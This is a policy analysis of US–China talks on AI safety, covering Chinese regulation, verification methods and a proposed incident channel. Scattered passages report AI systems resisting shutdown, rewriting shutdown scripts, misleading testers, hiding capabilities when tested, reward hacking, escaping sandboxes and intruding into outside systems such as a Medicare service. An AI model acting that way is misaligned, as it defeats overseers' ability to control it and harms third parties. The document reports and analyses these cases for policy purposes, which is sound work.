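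McGuire also sees a longer pattern, in which leading Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests within nine months of the Cuban Missile Crisis, but Chinese leaders have never had a comparable scare.

*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, adds that an agreement nobody can verify constrains only the side that complies. Its main example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed before secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. Its other example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships. Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934 and began building without limits,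 while the other powers had spent years planning their navies around the treaty. The institute therefore favours a crisis channel and voluntary norms but does not want American officials to sign any limits on AI. By contrast, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* reports a request for a formal agreement covering the development, testing and use of frontier models.

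The biological example fits AI better than the naval one. The convention had no inspectors, and a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory. Japan, by contrast, gave public notice that it was leaving the naval treaty, so the other powers had a chance to respond. Inspectors could count AI chips, as the MIRI treaty proposes, even if they missed small clusters and research, although the institute claims that AI has nothing like naval tonnage to measure.

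According to Harding and Smith, after Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China generally carried out some commitments that were easy to verify, such as buying soybeans and suspending certain trade rules. It did less about the chemicals used to make fentanyl, where it had reversed similar measures in 2024. Trade promises are an imperfect guide to AI, but this record supports signing only agreements that inspectors can check, rather than refusing to sign any.

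### Refusing to talk, talking from strength and leaving chips out

Few American politicians reject talks with China outright. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, came close in May when he told Semafor that he was not sure China was a trustworthy partner and that a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Andy Kim, another Democrat, was open to the idea, and the Republican James Lankford supported it.

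Blumenthal's worry about theft is a good reason to limit what Americans share, but a weaker reason to avoid official dialogue. Officials can report an incident without describing how a model works. American laboratories also decide who uses their models, and Semafor noted that Anthropic had refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos. Anthropic believes that Chinese laboratories already use thousands of fake accounts to collect American models' answers and train their own models on them, a practice called distillation that requires no official dialogue.

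In May, Bessent told CNBC (2026) that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that he doubted the two governments would be having such discussions if China were that far ahead. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported his further claim that Beijing wanted to talk about guardrails because of the American lead. That may be true and still not be reassuring, since McGuire also thinks China wants to talk because it wants to catch up, but expects it to ask for chips.

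Others link American strength to talks with China. CNAS (2026), the Washington think tank that published *Red Lines*, presented talks on military AI, starting with nuclear weapons, as a chance for Trump to demonstrate American strength. Mark Beall, one of the three researchers who visited Shanghai and Beijing in April, argued in Townhall (2026) that Trump had leverage through inputs that China needs. Beall wanted guardrails on weaponization and runaway AI, without the broader concession he believed Xi wanted. Anthropic also supports safety talks, but thinks they are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large.

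McGuire turns this into a plan in which the United States would hold talks on safety alone, refuse to discuss export controls, and tighten those controls as far as it could. He estimates that this "maximum pressure" could widen the American lead from eight months to between 18 and 24. He expects that Beijing would then fear American AI enough to want an agreement that put modest limits on both countries, and would comply because better American models could detect any cheating. The only alternatives he sees are to let China catch up and hope for the best, or to wait for a disaster that changes its leaders' minds.

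The plan's final step is its weakest. Washington would have the most leverage when it was far ahead, but it would then have the least reason to limit its own companies. McGuire calls an agreement impossible to verify today, and he does not explain how better models would find a hidden data centre or a secret research team. China can also apply pressure. Harding and Smith observe that the Trump administration has generally been less confrontational since April 2025, when Beijing announced restrictions on exports of critical minerals.

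Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment wants chips left out of the talks for a different reason. He rejects "chips for safety", a deal in which the United States would ease its chip controls in return for Chinese promises of stronger safety measures. He also considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition unrealistic and undesirable. But he thinks useful talks can begin now, without waiting for a longer American lead, because some Chinese institutions have started to take extreme risks seriously. MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude both chips and access to American models from the talks.

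Trading chips for safety promises is attractive because chips are what Beijing most wants. But Washington could not take the chips back once Nvidia had delivered them, while Beijing could neglect its promises at any time. The chips would also help Chinese laboratories build more capable models, which would increase the danger if the promises failed.

Beall's approach resembles such a deal. If Washington threatens to tighten controls unless Beijing accepts guardrails, it implies that it will hold off if Beijing agrees. Singer's approach avoids this but gives American negotiators little to offer a Chinese government that does not already want safer AI.

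### Why Beijing connects chips with safety

Chinese analysts do not accept that chips and safety are separate subjects. The Fudan researchers call chips the most consequential and most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in AI talks. They say Beijing was unenthusiastic about the H200 offer partly because buyers would in effect share their payments with the American government. The chips would also pass through the United States for testing, where China feared that someone might tamper with them or install a backdoor. The researchers expect China to keep talking about safety but to reject "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access.

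Beijing also suspects that Washington could use safety as a means of control. In a September column in Jewish World Review, Catherine Thorbecke cites a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. That month the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic called for the two countries to coordinate a slowdown. According to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), people in China took this as an attempt to preserve the American lead. The suspicion was plausible, because Anthropic had published a paper on how to preserve that lead four months earlier.

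Thorbecke wants to keep safety talks separate from the economic contest, but the American government does not fully separate the two. It takes a share of the revenue from H200 sales, and the officials who discuss tariffs with China also discuss AI. In September, Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer accused Trump of being the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted Congress to set the policy by law, which would make the controls harder to trade away. The White House replied that it had the most rigorous export controls in modern history.

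Controls and safety talks can coexist. The November rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and they still discussed AI. But nobody outside the two governments knows whether the controls have made Chinese officials less frank. Supporters of the controls can also point out that China was refusing substantive arms control with Washington long before it had any complaint about AI chips.

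People who favour immediate talks with China deny that talking rewards Beijing. Kelly and colleagues write that common cause on shared risks "is not a concession", and that staying away would only exclude Americans while others design the rules. Washington can also learn from talks how large its lead is and how China is using AI. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, who said that talking is how the United States gets "visibility into where China is going".

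Chu's argument should appeal to people who see China mainly as a rival, but it also shows why Beijing might be guarded. She suggested that Americans could learn about China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. A Chinese official who read that would have good reason to send diplomats rather than engineers to the next meeting.

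## Does Beijing act on severe AI risks?

Sheehan and Singer want American and Chinese officials to discuss AI testing partly because they think some Chinese institutions have begun to take extreme risks seriously. McGuire expects Beijing to use such talks mainly to get technology. Some evidence of who is right comes from what the Chinese government makes its own companies do outside any negotiations with the United States.

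If Beijing takes severe risks seriously, it should be placing burdens on companies, for example by making them test models for dangerous abilities and hold back any that fail. If it doesn't, severe risks should appear mostly in speeches and voluntary documents, while the rules with penalties protect the party's control of information and the country's technology. Binding rules are therefore the best evidence, and leaders' words are the weakest. Standards, enforcement, funding and company practice fall in between.

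### Binding rules and draft laws

China issued two sets of binding AI rules in April 2026, and both mostly concern dangers other than severe AI risks. The first bars companies that offer AI companions from providing minors with a virtual partner or relative. According to AI Safety in China, regulators dropped a draft requirement for a human to take over when a user seemed suicidal, and asked for "necessary intervention measures" instead.

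The second set of rules, on research ethics, could apply to severe risks. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review AI projects before work begins, and some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. The draft called for committees only "where conditions permit", but the final text removed that phrase. A committee could in principle stop a dangerous experiment, but state institutes, including CAICT, are still planning the standards that committees will apply.

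Other measures are weaker. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that a revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentioned AI but gave developers no new duties. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued joint guidelines on AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a risk, but inspectors have little to measure when developers are only told to improve.

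Two of the three groups of scholars that have drafted model AI laws now write about extreme risks. AI Safety in China reports that the group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants developers to monitor models throughout their life, to prevent catastrophes that start with loss of control or a chain of failures. The group at the China University of Political Science and Law wants technical standards, warning systems and accountability for such risks. The third group, at Nanjing University, wrote a 13-page draft that bans uses such as terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance and leaves most details to later regulations.

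Sun Xiaobo, a foreign ministry official, said in August that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation, though in April two articles in state media had argued against a single AI law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that scholars' debates have had limited influence on policy and the CAC prefers to work through TC260's documents.

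### TC260's frameworks and standards

TC260 has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. Each version has addressed loss of control more concretely than the last.

| Version | What TC260 wrote about loss of control |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Nobody can rule out that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control |
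| 2.0 (2025) | This could follow a sudden leap in AI's intelligence, and "preventing loss of control" becomes a governing principle |
| 3.0 (2026) | Some models have reportedly resisted shutdown, misled testers and broken into outside systems, and AI has begun to speed up its own improvement |

The first two versions of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* described a possible future, while version 3.0 (2026) cites reports of models that rewrote or disabled shutdown scripts, and of others that hid what they could do once they noticed they were being tested. Its example of a model that escaped a test environment and entered real systems matches the OpenAI agent's intrusion at Hugging Face. It also raises the question of whether people will be able to foresee and control AI that improves itself.

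TC260 calls deceptive behaviour an "inherent" risk, meaning a flaw in the technology itself. Xi used the same term at WAIC in July, and Arcesati, writing in DigiChina's forum, took it as one sign that he might worry about how models are designed. TC260's usage partly supports that reading, but the committee also counts hallucinations and foreign export controls that cut off China's chip supply as inherent risks.

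Version 2.0 warned that terrorists could use AI to learn about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and so get around existing controls. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported that the CAC had drawn attention to biological risks from AI as well as loss of control. TC260 also wants countries to work out common principles for catastrophic AI risks, but none of these statements requires a model to pass a test.

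The framework is voluntary, and its drafters call innovation the "first priority". The Carnegie Endowment still considered version 2.0 a useful sign of how Chinese policy advisers think and a possible preview of technical standards and regulations. That version introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, expected the levels to lead to new national standards (*TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*).

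TC260's new AI safety working group, announced in March 2026, is the body most likely to write them. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, and its four vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cyber emergency team, a police research institute and a state centre for security testing. Concordia AI is a member. At the first meeting Zhou urged the group to anticipate frontier risks, but none of the six priorities that TC260 published a few days later was specifically about biological misuse or loss of control. The priorities included agents, guardrails, data protection and human-like chatbots.

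Concordia AI noted that TC260's emergency-response guidelines of September 2025 also did not explicitly address frontier risks. The guidelines set out how organisations should classify, grade and respond to AI security incidents, providing the kind of common vocabulary that an AI incident channel would need.

### Enforcement and money

Chinese regulators enforce content tests that a public chatbot must pass before the CAC will register it. They could use the same procedure for severe risks, stopping the launch of models that help people make pathogens or attack computers. They do not appear to have publicly delayed or blocked any model on those grounds.

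The state can act fast. When OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent nicknamed "lobster", spread across China in early 2026, the industry ministry issued a warning on 5 February. The national cyber emergency team followed in mid-March, and a week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". TC260 then drafted a guide to installing and using the agent safely. The agencies were mostly concerned with data leaks, malicious plugins and false information, and most of what they issued was advice.

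Chinese officials forced the developer of Manus, an AI agent built in China, to reverse its sale to Meta. The company had moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December for at least $2 billion. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, reports that several ministries began investigating within two weeks. In April 2026 the state planning agency's office for reviewing foreign investment ordered the companies to undo the deal, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. Beijing was protecting Chinese technology from a foreign buyer, and no regulator has intervened as forcefully over a dangerous capability.

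There is little evidence about funding for any of the research groups, not just the independent ones. EconoTimes reports that most of the groups are at universities, so the state presumably pays for much of their work through ordinary research budgets. The rise in safety papers suggests that this support has grown, but nobody has published a total.

### What the companies do

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is the best example of a Chinese company making a sacrifice for safety. It held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, trained the model to refuse malicious requests, and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. But the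 company chose the length of the delay itself, and announcing that a model is too good at hacking to release immediately also advertises the model's abilities.

DeepSeek has been frank about some of its problems. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a paper that calls the behaviour of AI agents "untrustworthy". In October, Concordia AI covered the company's efforts to stop agents from reward hacking, or getting a high score without properly doing the task. Reward hacking also makes agents less useful, so DeepSeek would have commercial reasons to prevent it even if it cared little about severe risks. It had less to gain commercially from paying Concordia AI for an assessment whose findings it could not change.

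Moonshot released Kimi K3 with open weights in July. In August the model got out of a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software. The Straits Times said the sandbox belonged to Britain's AI Security Institute, while Thorbecke credited the finding to an American company, Frontier Security. Concordia AI reported that Moonshot had curbed Kimi's use for offensive hacking by late October. If the curbs apply only to Moonshot's own service, they do not affect people who run the weights themselves.

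ByteDance had set up a new safety department by mid-October. The department would be strong evidence of a change if it could delay a product over its developers' objections, but it may exist mainly to deal with regulators. In February, thirteen Chinese companies had signed commitments on agent safety under an industry alliance. As with earlier pledges, outsiders need to know whether the companies keep these commitments.

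Some Chinese executives doubt that their models are dangerous yet. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could "also feel the risks" that worry American companies. Such doubt would explain the modest precautions without implying bad faith. But it is a poor basis for safety policy, because a developer who waits to feel a risk may discover it only after publishing the model's weights.

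### What leaders say

Xi's public statements carry more weight than a scholar's or a company's because officials are expected to act on them. Two months after he spoke at WAIC in July, the standards committee TC260 added the four measures he had asked for, from laws to emergency response, to version 3.0 of its framework almost word for word. His speech therefore affected the framework, though it is still voluntary.

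Other officials emphasise foreign threats. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model built for cybersecurity could endanger China's critical infrastructure. That is a severe risk by most definitions, but Chen's answer was to strengthen China's own security. Beijing also rejected American proposals to slow development. Lee reports that before meeting Xi that month, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

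### Why Beijing lets companies publish their best models

Sceptics can fairly ask why a government that feared AI misuse would let companies publish the weights of their strongest models. In July, Xi urged his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) noted that he spoke a day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, and that he warned about AI's rapid progress in the same speech.

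The policy benefits China. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes open weights as a hedge against American chip controls, a way to build demand for Chinese chips, and a way to spread Chinese technical standards in developing countries. In Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, Graham Webster adds that Chinese start-ups have too few chips to serve many users while they train their next models. Open weights let other people run the models on their own computers, and the start-ups still gain attention, investment and staff.

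Some Chinese developers also see openness as a safety measure, because it stops a few companies from controlling the best AI. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a widely shared post that the most advanced AI should be open and cheap for everyone, and that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it (translated by Zhang, 2026, in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). Liu's argument addresses the concentration of power, but open release does nothing to stop a terrorist from using the same model.

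Chinese experts are more divided than the policy suggests. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, think open models do not urgently need regulation but that a jump in capabilities could quickly change this. They point out that China has no adequate system for assessing an open model's risks or tracking where it spreads. They propose a permanent assessment centre and stricter treatment of capable models that would be dangerous in malicious hands. TC260 takes a similar middle position in version 3.0. It acknowledges that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy, but also faults closed models because outsiders cannot check how their safeguards work.

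How soon an expert expects dangerous AI also matters. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who has signed several IDAIS statements, estimated in a December 2025 lecture that highly autonomous general AI was 15 to 20 years away. He also said that the risk of AI helping with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons had already risen from low to medium. If general AI is that far off, developers have time to keep publishing model weights, but the increased weapons risk is a reason to begin restricting some of them now.

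The Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing may introduce "tiered governance", under which it would review open models according to their risk. That would let most releases continue and give officials a way to stop the most dangerous ones.

### The October 2026 export controls

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The public could comment until 15 November.

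| Activity | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Exporting technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code | Ban |
| Exporting models trained on the state's "core data", or high-performance agents for defence and critical infrastructure | Ban |
| Exporting AI-assisted methods for finding software flaws | Licence |
| Installing a restricted model on computers abroad | Licence, automatic in lower-risk cases such as the company's own cloud |
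| Releasing restricted technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Serving foreign users through a website, an app or a programming interface | No restriction |
| Sharing technology that is already public | No restriction |

According to Rong, a model counts as restricted if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, if it has at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranks among the world's ten most capable. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 exceed the size threshold. The published versions of Kimi and Qwen are exempt because they are already public, but ERNIE 5.0 is not exempt because it is closed. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and qualifies through its ranking, but it is also exempt because anyone can download it.

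One part of the policy has been in force since 16 October. It requires exporters of the listed technologies to register before they transfer ownership of the technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreigner take control of the company that owns it. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) applied this to exports already under way as well as new ones. The rule would have applied to the sale of Manus.

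The ministry gave safety as one reason for the controls. Its spokesperson said that non-state groups or other malicious actors could use AI that writes malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, and that the controls would help keep AI under human control. The ban on exporting such technology fits that explanation. The general thresholds fit it less well, because they measure a model's size and rank, not the harm it could do. The Biden administration also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 2023, but to require developers to report their safety tests.

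The draft's treatment of open weights shows most clearly that, as written, it protects the ownership of Chinese technology much better than it protects the public from misuse. A foreign company would need permission to buy an unpublished model, but a criminal could download the same model once its developer had published it under an automatic licence. The draft could still become useful for safety. It exempts only technology that is already public, so a laboratory would apparently need a licence before publishing a new top-ten model. Officials could refuse it, although the ministry has promised almost immediate approval.

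The draft also favours Beijing's partners. Xinhua quotes the spokesperson as promising easier exports to WAICO members when they need technology for training or shared rule-making.

### Is Chinese "AI safety" a different thing?

China Media Project argued in 2025 that Western researchers wrongly infer shared aims from Chinese developers' use of the same phrase. It pointed to the safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024, which Singer had read as a "surprising consensus" with foreign developers on safeguards. Ten of the signatories also helped write the content-testing standard described earlier, which puts political risks first. China Media Project concluded that the companies probably meant much the same thing by "safety" in both documents.

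Its researcher Alex Colville then looked at the standard's sample questions. They treat human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power, and some academic research or public art as possible extremism. When he asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1 only praised the government's work. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some programmes but also promoted official ones. Colville adds that a state's power to shape what people read is itself one of the catastrophic risks some safety researchers fear.

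Sheehan reads the same policy documents differently. He thinks the Chinese term has gradually expanded to include international concerns, such as existential risks, alongside the older political ones. TC260's later texts support him because they cover models that copy themselves or disable a shutdown script, which are risks unrelated to censorship. An expert commentary on the CAC's website, cited by The Straits Times, says the principle of preventing loss of control is meant to guard against threats to human survival. Most of this evidence appeared after China Media Project's article.

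The party also has its own reasons to fear AI that nobody controls. Thorbecke points to Xi's interest in maintaining order, which gives Xi a motive to reduce the risk whether or not he shares Western values.

China Media Project is right that the rules with force are the ones on content. Content tests are compulsory, but no comparable rule makes developers test whether their models deceive people or help with pathogens. The evidence does not show that the frontier provisions are a disguise for censorship. The evidence is consistent with a government that enforces political control now and takes severe risks seriously enough to study them and write them into its plans, but has not yet made its companies give up much to prevent them. Such a government might readily share testing methods but refuse limits that would slow its companies.

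### What would settle the matter

The first thing to watch is the working group's next standards plan. TC260 wrote the current one in January 2025, before versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the framework. If the new plan includes tests with a pass mark for biological misuse or loss of control, and the CAC makes registration depend on passing them, Beijing will be regulating frontier risks as strictly as political ones. If TC260 publishes a fourth version of the framework in 2027 and companies still face no such test, the sceptics' case will be much stronger.

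A decision about a particular model would be even better evidence. Regulators might delay a release because the model was too good at hacking, or refuse an open-source licence because of the danger. CAICT could also provide evidence by publishing named companies' results for the deception, loss-of-control and weapons-related risks it added to its benchmark in February 2026. The test categories it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these risks. A longer delay by Moonshot or DeepSeek would show that Z.ai's delay was not an isolated case.

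A general ban on publishing the weights of the best models would be harder to interpret, because Beijing could want it either to prevent misuse or to keep valuable technology at home. Limits on who could download dangerous weights inside China would suggest that it was worried about misuse, because a government worried about competitors would mainly stop the weights from going abroad.

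## Can rivals share safety work and check each other's promises?

A government that is worried about severe AI risks may still refuse to discuss them with a rival. Its experts could give away knowledge that helps the rival build stronger AI, and it may be unable to tell whether the rival keeps its promises. American critics of agreements with China raise both objections, and Chinese officials have as much reason to raise them about the United States. The strength of both objections depends on what the two sides would share and promise.

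### How safety work can help a rival

Some methods that make a model safer also make it more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more of the kind people prefer. This reduces harmful answers and makes a chatbot much better at following instructions, so a country that taught its rival a similar method would improve the rival's products. Other safety work exposes weaknesses. Experts who study how AI could attack a power grid need to know where the grid is vulnerable, and they may reveal those weak points to anyone they work with.

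Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, offer a way to sort the risky projects from the harmless ones. They consider whether a joint project could:

- advance the most capable AI in general, including its dangerous abilities
- help the rival more than it helps the country that shares
- reveal secrets about something other than AI, such as critical infrastructure
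- let a hostile participant do harm, for example by planting a backdoor (a hidden way in) in shared software

They then rate four areas of research. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as company safety frameworks and standards for reporting incidents. Verification covers ways to confirm claims about AI systems or data centres. Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research, and evaluations are tests of what models can do.

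| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival in particular | Reveals other secrets | Allows harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

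Bucknall and colleagues conclude that protocols and verification suit cooperation better than evaluations and infrastructure, although they don't advise against any of the four. Their ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement, and the paper does not estimate how much good each kind of cooperation would do. All 22 contributors work at institutions in Europe and North America, so the ratings are weak evidence of what the Chinese government would consider safe to share.

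The ranking is awkward for current diplomacy because Treasury Secretary Bessent and Sheehan both want the two countries to compare how they test models, which falls under evaluations. Bucknall and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by working on harmless subjects, such as a model's tendency to give false or biased answers. But official talks are meant to address severe risks, and the tests for those risks contain the most sensitive knowledge.

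Suppose American and Chinese officials write a common form for reporting AI incidents, with spaces for the time, the kind of system and the severity of the harm. The blank form contains no secrets, doesn't help anyone build a better model, and gives neither side access to the other's computers. The main danger is political, because governments often push for standards that favour themselves. Beijing might, for instance, want "incident" to include a chatbot criticising the Communist Party.

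Suppose the two governments jointly test whether an unreleased American model can help someone engineer a pathogen. The testers would have to draw out the model's full ability, and the methods for doing so can improve any model. For example, telling models to "think step by step" began as a simple instruction that raised scores on many tasks, and developers have since built it into some reasoning models. The test questions would reveal which steps American biologists consider hardest. Anyone trying to build a model that can help engineer a pathogen could use the scoring system to measure progress, and testers could use their access to tamper with the American model.

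The two governments would expose less if they discussed only general approaches to testing, as Sheehan suggests. They could also use a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that runs one side's test questions on the other side's model and shows both sides only the score. Bucknall and colleagues point to early demonstrations that such an environment can keep test data private, but a rival would have to trust the enclave's hardware.

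Much information already passes between the two countries without official talks, which is relevant to critics' worry that such talks would leak more. American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, and China has been the Americans' most frequent foreign partner on AI safety papers since 2017. Official talks about published methods would add little to this, but talks that included classified tests or unpublished company research would add much more.

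Governments have sometimes shared safety technology with their enemies. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. AI developers have few safeguards they could share this way, because many are part of the model's training.

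The second Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) cites the Bucknall paper for the idea that rivals often share an interest in safety research. Bengio and Bucknall worked on both texts, so the Consensus is not independent support for the paper. But the Consensus has Chinese contributors, which makes it better evidence that the idea is acceptable in China.

### What each side could check

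Verification can reveal less than an open-ended investigation because the inspector only has to confirm a claim the other side has made. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. An inspector could similarly confirm how many chips an AI facility holds without learning what the company uses them for.

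However, a promise must be specific before anyone can check it. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed on minimum guardrails in Shenzhen, but Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions none. The promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons is clear enough, but neither country would let the other inspect its nuclear command system to confirm it.

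| Claim | How to check it | What the other side might learn | State of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chip is where its owner says | Time the chip's replies to servers in known places | The location of secret facilities | Feasible, but not part of any US–China arrangement |
| A data centre holds only the declared chips | Satellite images, then inspectors | The hardware, the layout and the security systems | Satellites exist; mutual inspections are only proposals |
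| A training run stayed below a limit | Records kept by the chips, and repeats of parts of the run | The training data, the code and the model itself | Laboratory experiments and designs |
| A company reported its test results honestly | Repeat the test, or use a sealed environment or a mathematical proof | Nothing new for open-weight models; for closed ones, ideally only the score | In use for open-weight models; early demonstrations for closed ones |

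A server can check a chip's location by timing its reply, because no signal travels faster than light. If the server sends a coded question and gets the right answer within five milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. A slow answer proves little, since the network may be busy. The chip proves its identity with a secret key, so an owner who copied the key could fake the chip's location. Bucknall and colleagues therefore want hardware that resists tampering, with spot checks of shipments in case that protection fails.

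Neither country would readily trust a checking device that the other had designed. Beijing already fears that the H200 chips it is offered may have been tampered with, and the location trackers that Congress is considering would enforce export controls, which is not a neutral purpose. A rival that helped design a checking device could also hide a flaw in it that let its own cheating go undetected. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such devices in the open and paying people who find flaws. They also mention designs that would work with any make of chip, so neither side would have to explain how its own chips work.

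Analysts can identify large data centres in satellite images by their buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, but cannot see what the chips inside are doing. Inspectors could count the chips, but they would also see the security systems and might notice weaknesses in them.

Counting chips is not enough to enforce a limit on training. According to the MIRI treaty's figures, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could reach the treaty's upper limit for most training, 10²⁴ operations, in about 28 hours. A company could declare a data centre of that size for serving customers, use it as declared for 99.7% of the year, and carry out a forbidden training run in the remaining time.

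**Training runs.** Inspectors would therefore need to know what the chips had done. Bucknall and colleagues cite a method by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud in which a developer hands over a record of the training, including the data, the code and saved copies of the unfinished model. An inspector then repeats parts of the run to see whether they give the same results. This could expose a missing stretch of training or a false claim about the data, but an inspector with the full record would have everything needed to copy the model.

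One possible answer is zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for showing that a computer carried out a calculation correctly without revealing what went into it. These proofs take far more computing than the calculation itself, so they are not yet practical for verifying the training of a frontier model. Another approach, formal verification, would prove mathematically that an AI system meets a written specification. Bucknall and colleagues consider those methods severely underdeveloped for language models.

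**Model evaluations.** Claims about open-weight models are the easiest to check. CAISI, for example, reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores. Chinese testers cannot do the same with the leading American models, whose weights are private. They can test those models through the companies' online services, but they have to trust that each model is the one the company described. An agreement on honest reporting would therefore be much easier for Washington to check than for Beijing, at least while China's best models stay open.

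Even a test run honestly can mislead if the model detects it and performs below its ability. Bengio and colleagues want tests that still work when this happens, secure access for independent testers, and ways to verify the AI systems that developers increasingly use to supervise other AI systems. These are research priorities, so governments cannot yet rely on them.

The R Street Institute is therefore right that nobody could verify a general limit on AI development today, and McGuire is right about most limits on training. But the argument doesn't apply to every agreement. Two governments could already check claims about open-weight models, and they could check claims about very large data centres once they agreed on access. A promise to warn each other of accidents doesn't require inspectors, though it raises other difficulties.

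### What the incident channel still lacks

The United States proposed the incident channel. *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented it as a means of communication, not a treaty, and that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said chip controls were excluded. Less than a week later, both governments announced that they would establish a channel.

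Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents the two sides would report, or what either should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

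In his 10 November speech, Bessent described warnings from either government about a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). That covers an American company losing control of an agent. It is less clear whether it covers a criminal in a third country who removes the safeguards from a Chinese open-weight model and uses it to attack a bank in Chicago. Beijing might not know about the attack, and might not consider the altered model its own.

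A case from June 2026 shows how hard it is to set the threshold. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened any patient's records. If the same model had entered a Chinese health ministry's system, American officials might have called it a minor fault and Chinese officials an intrusion by a foreign power.

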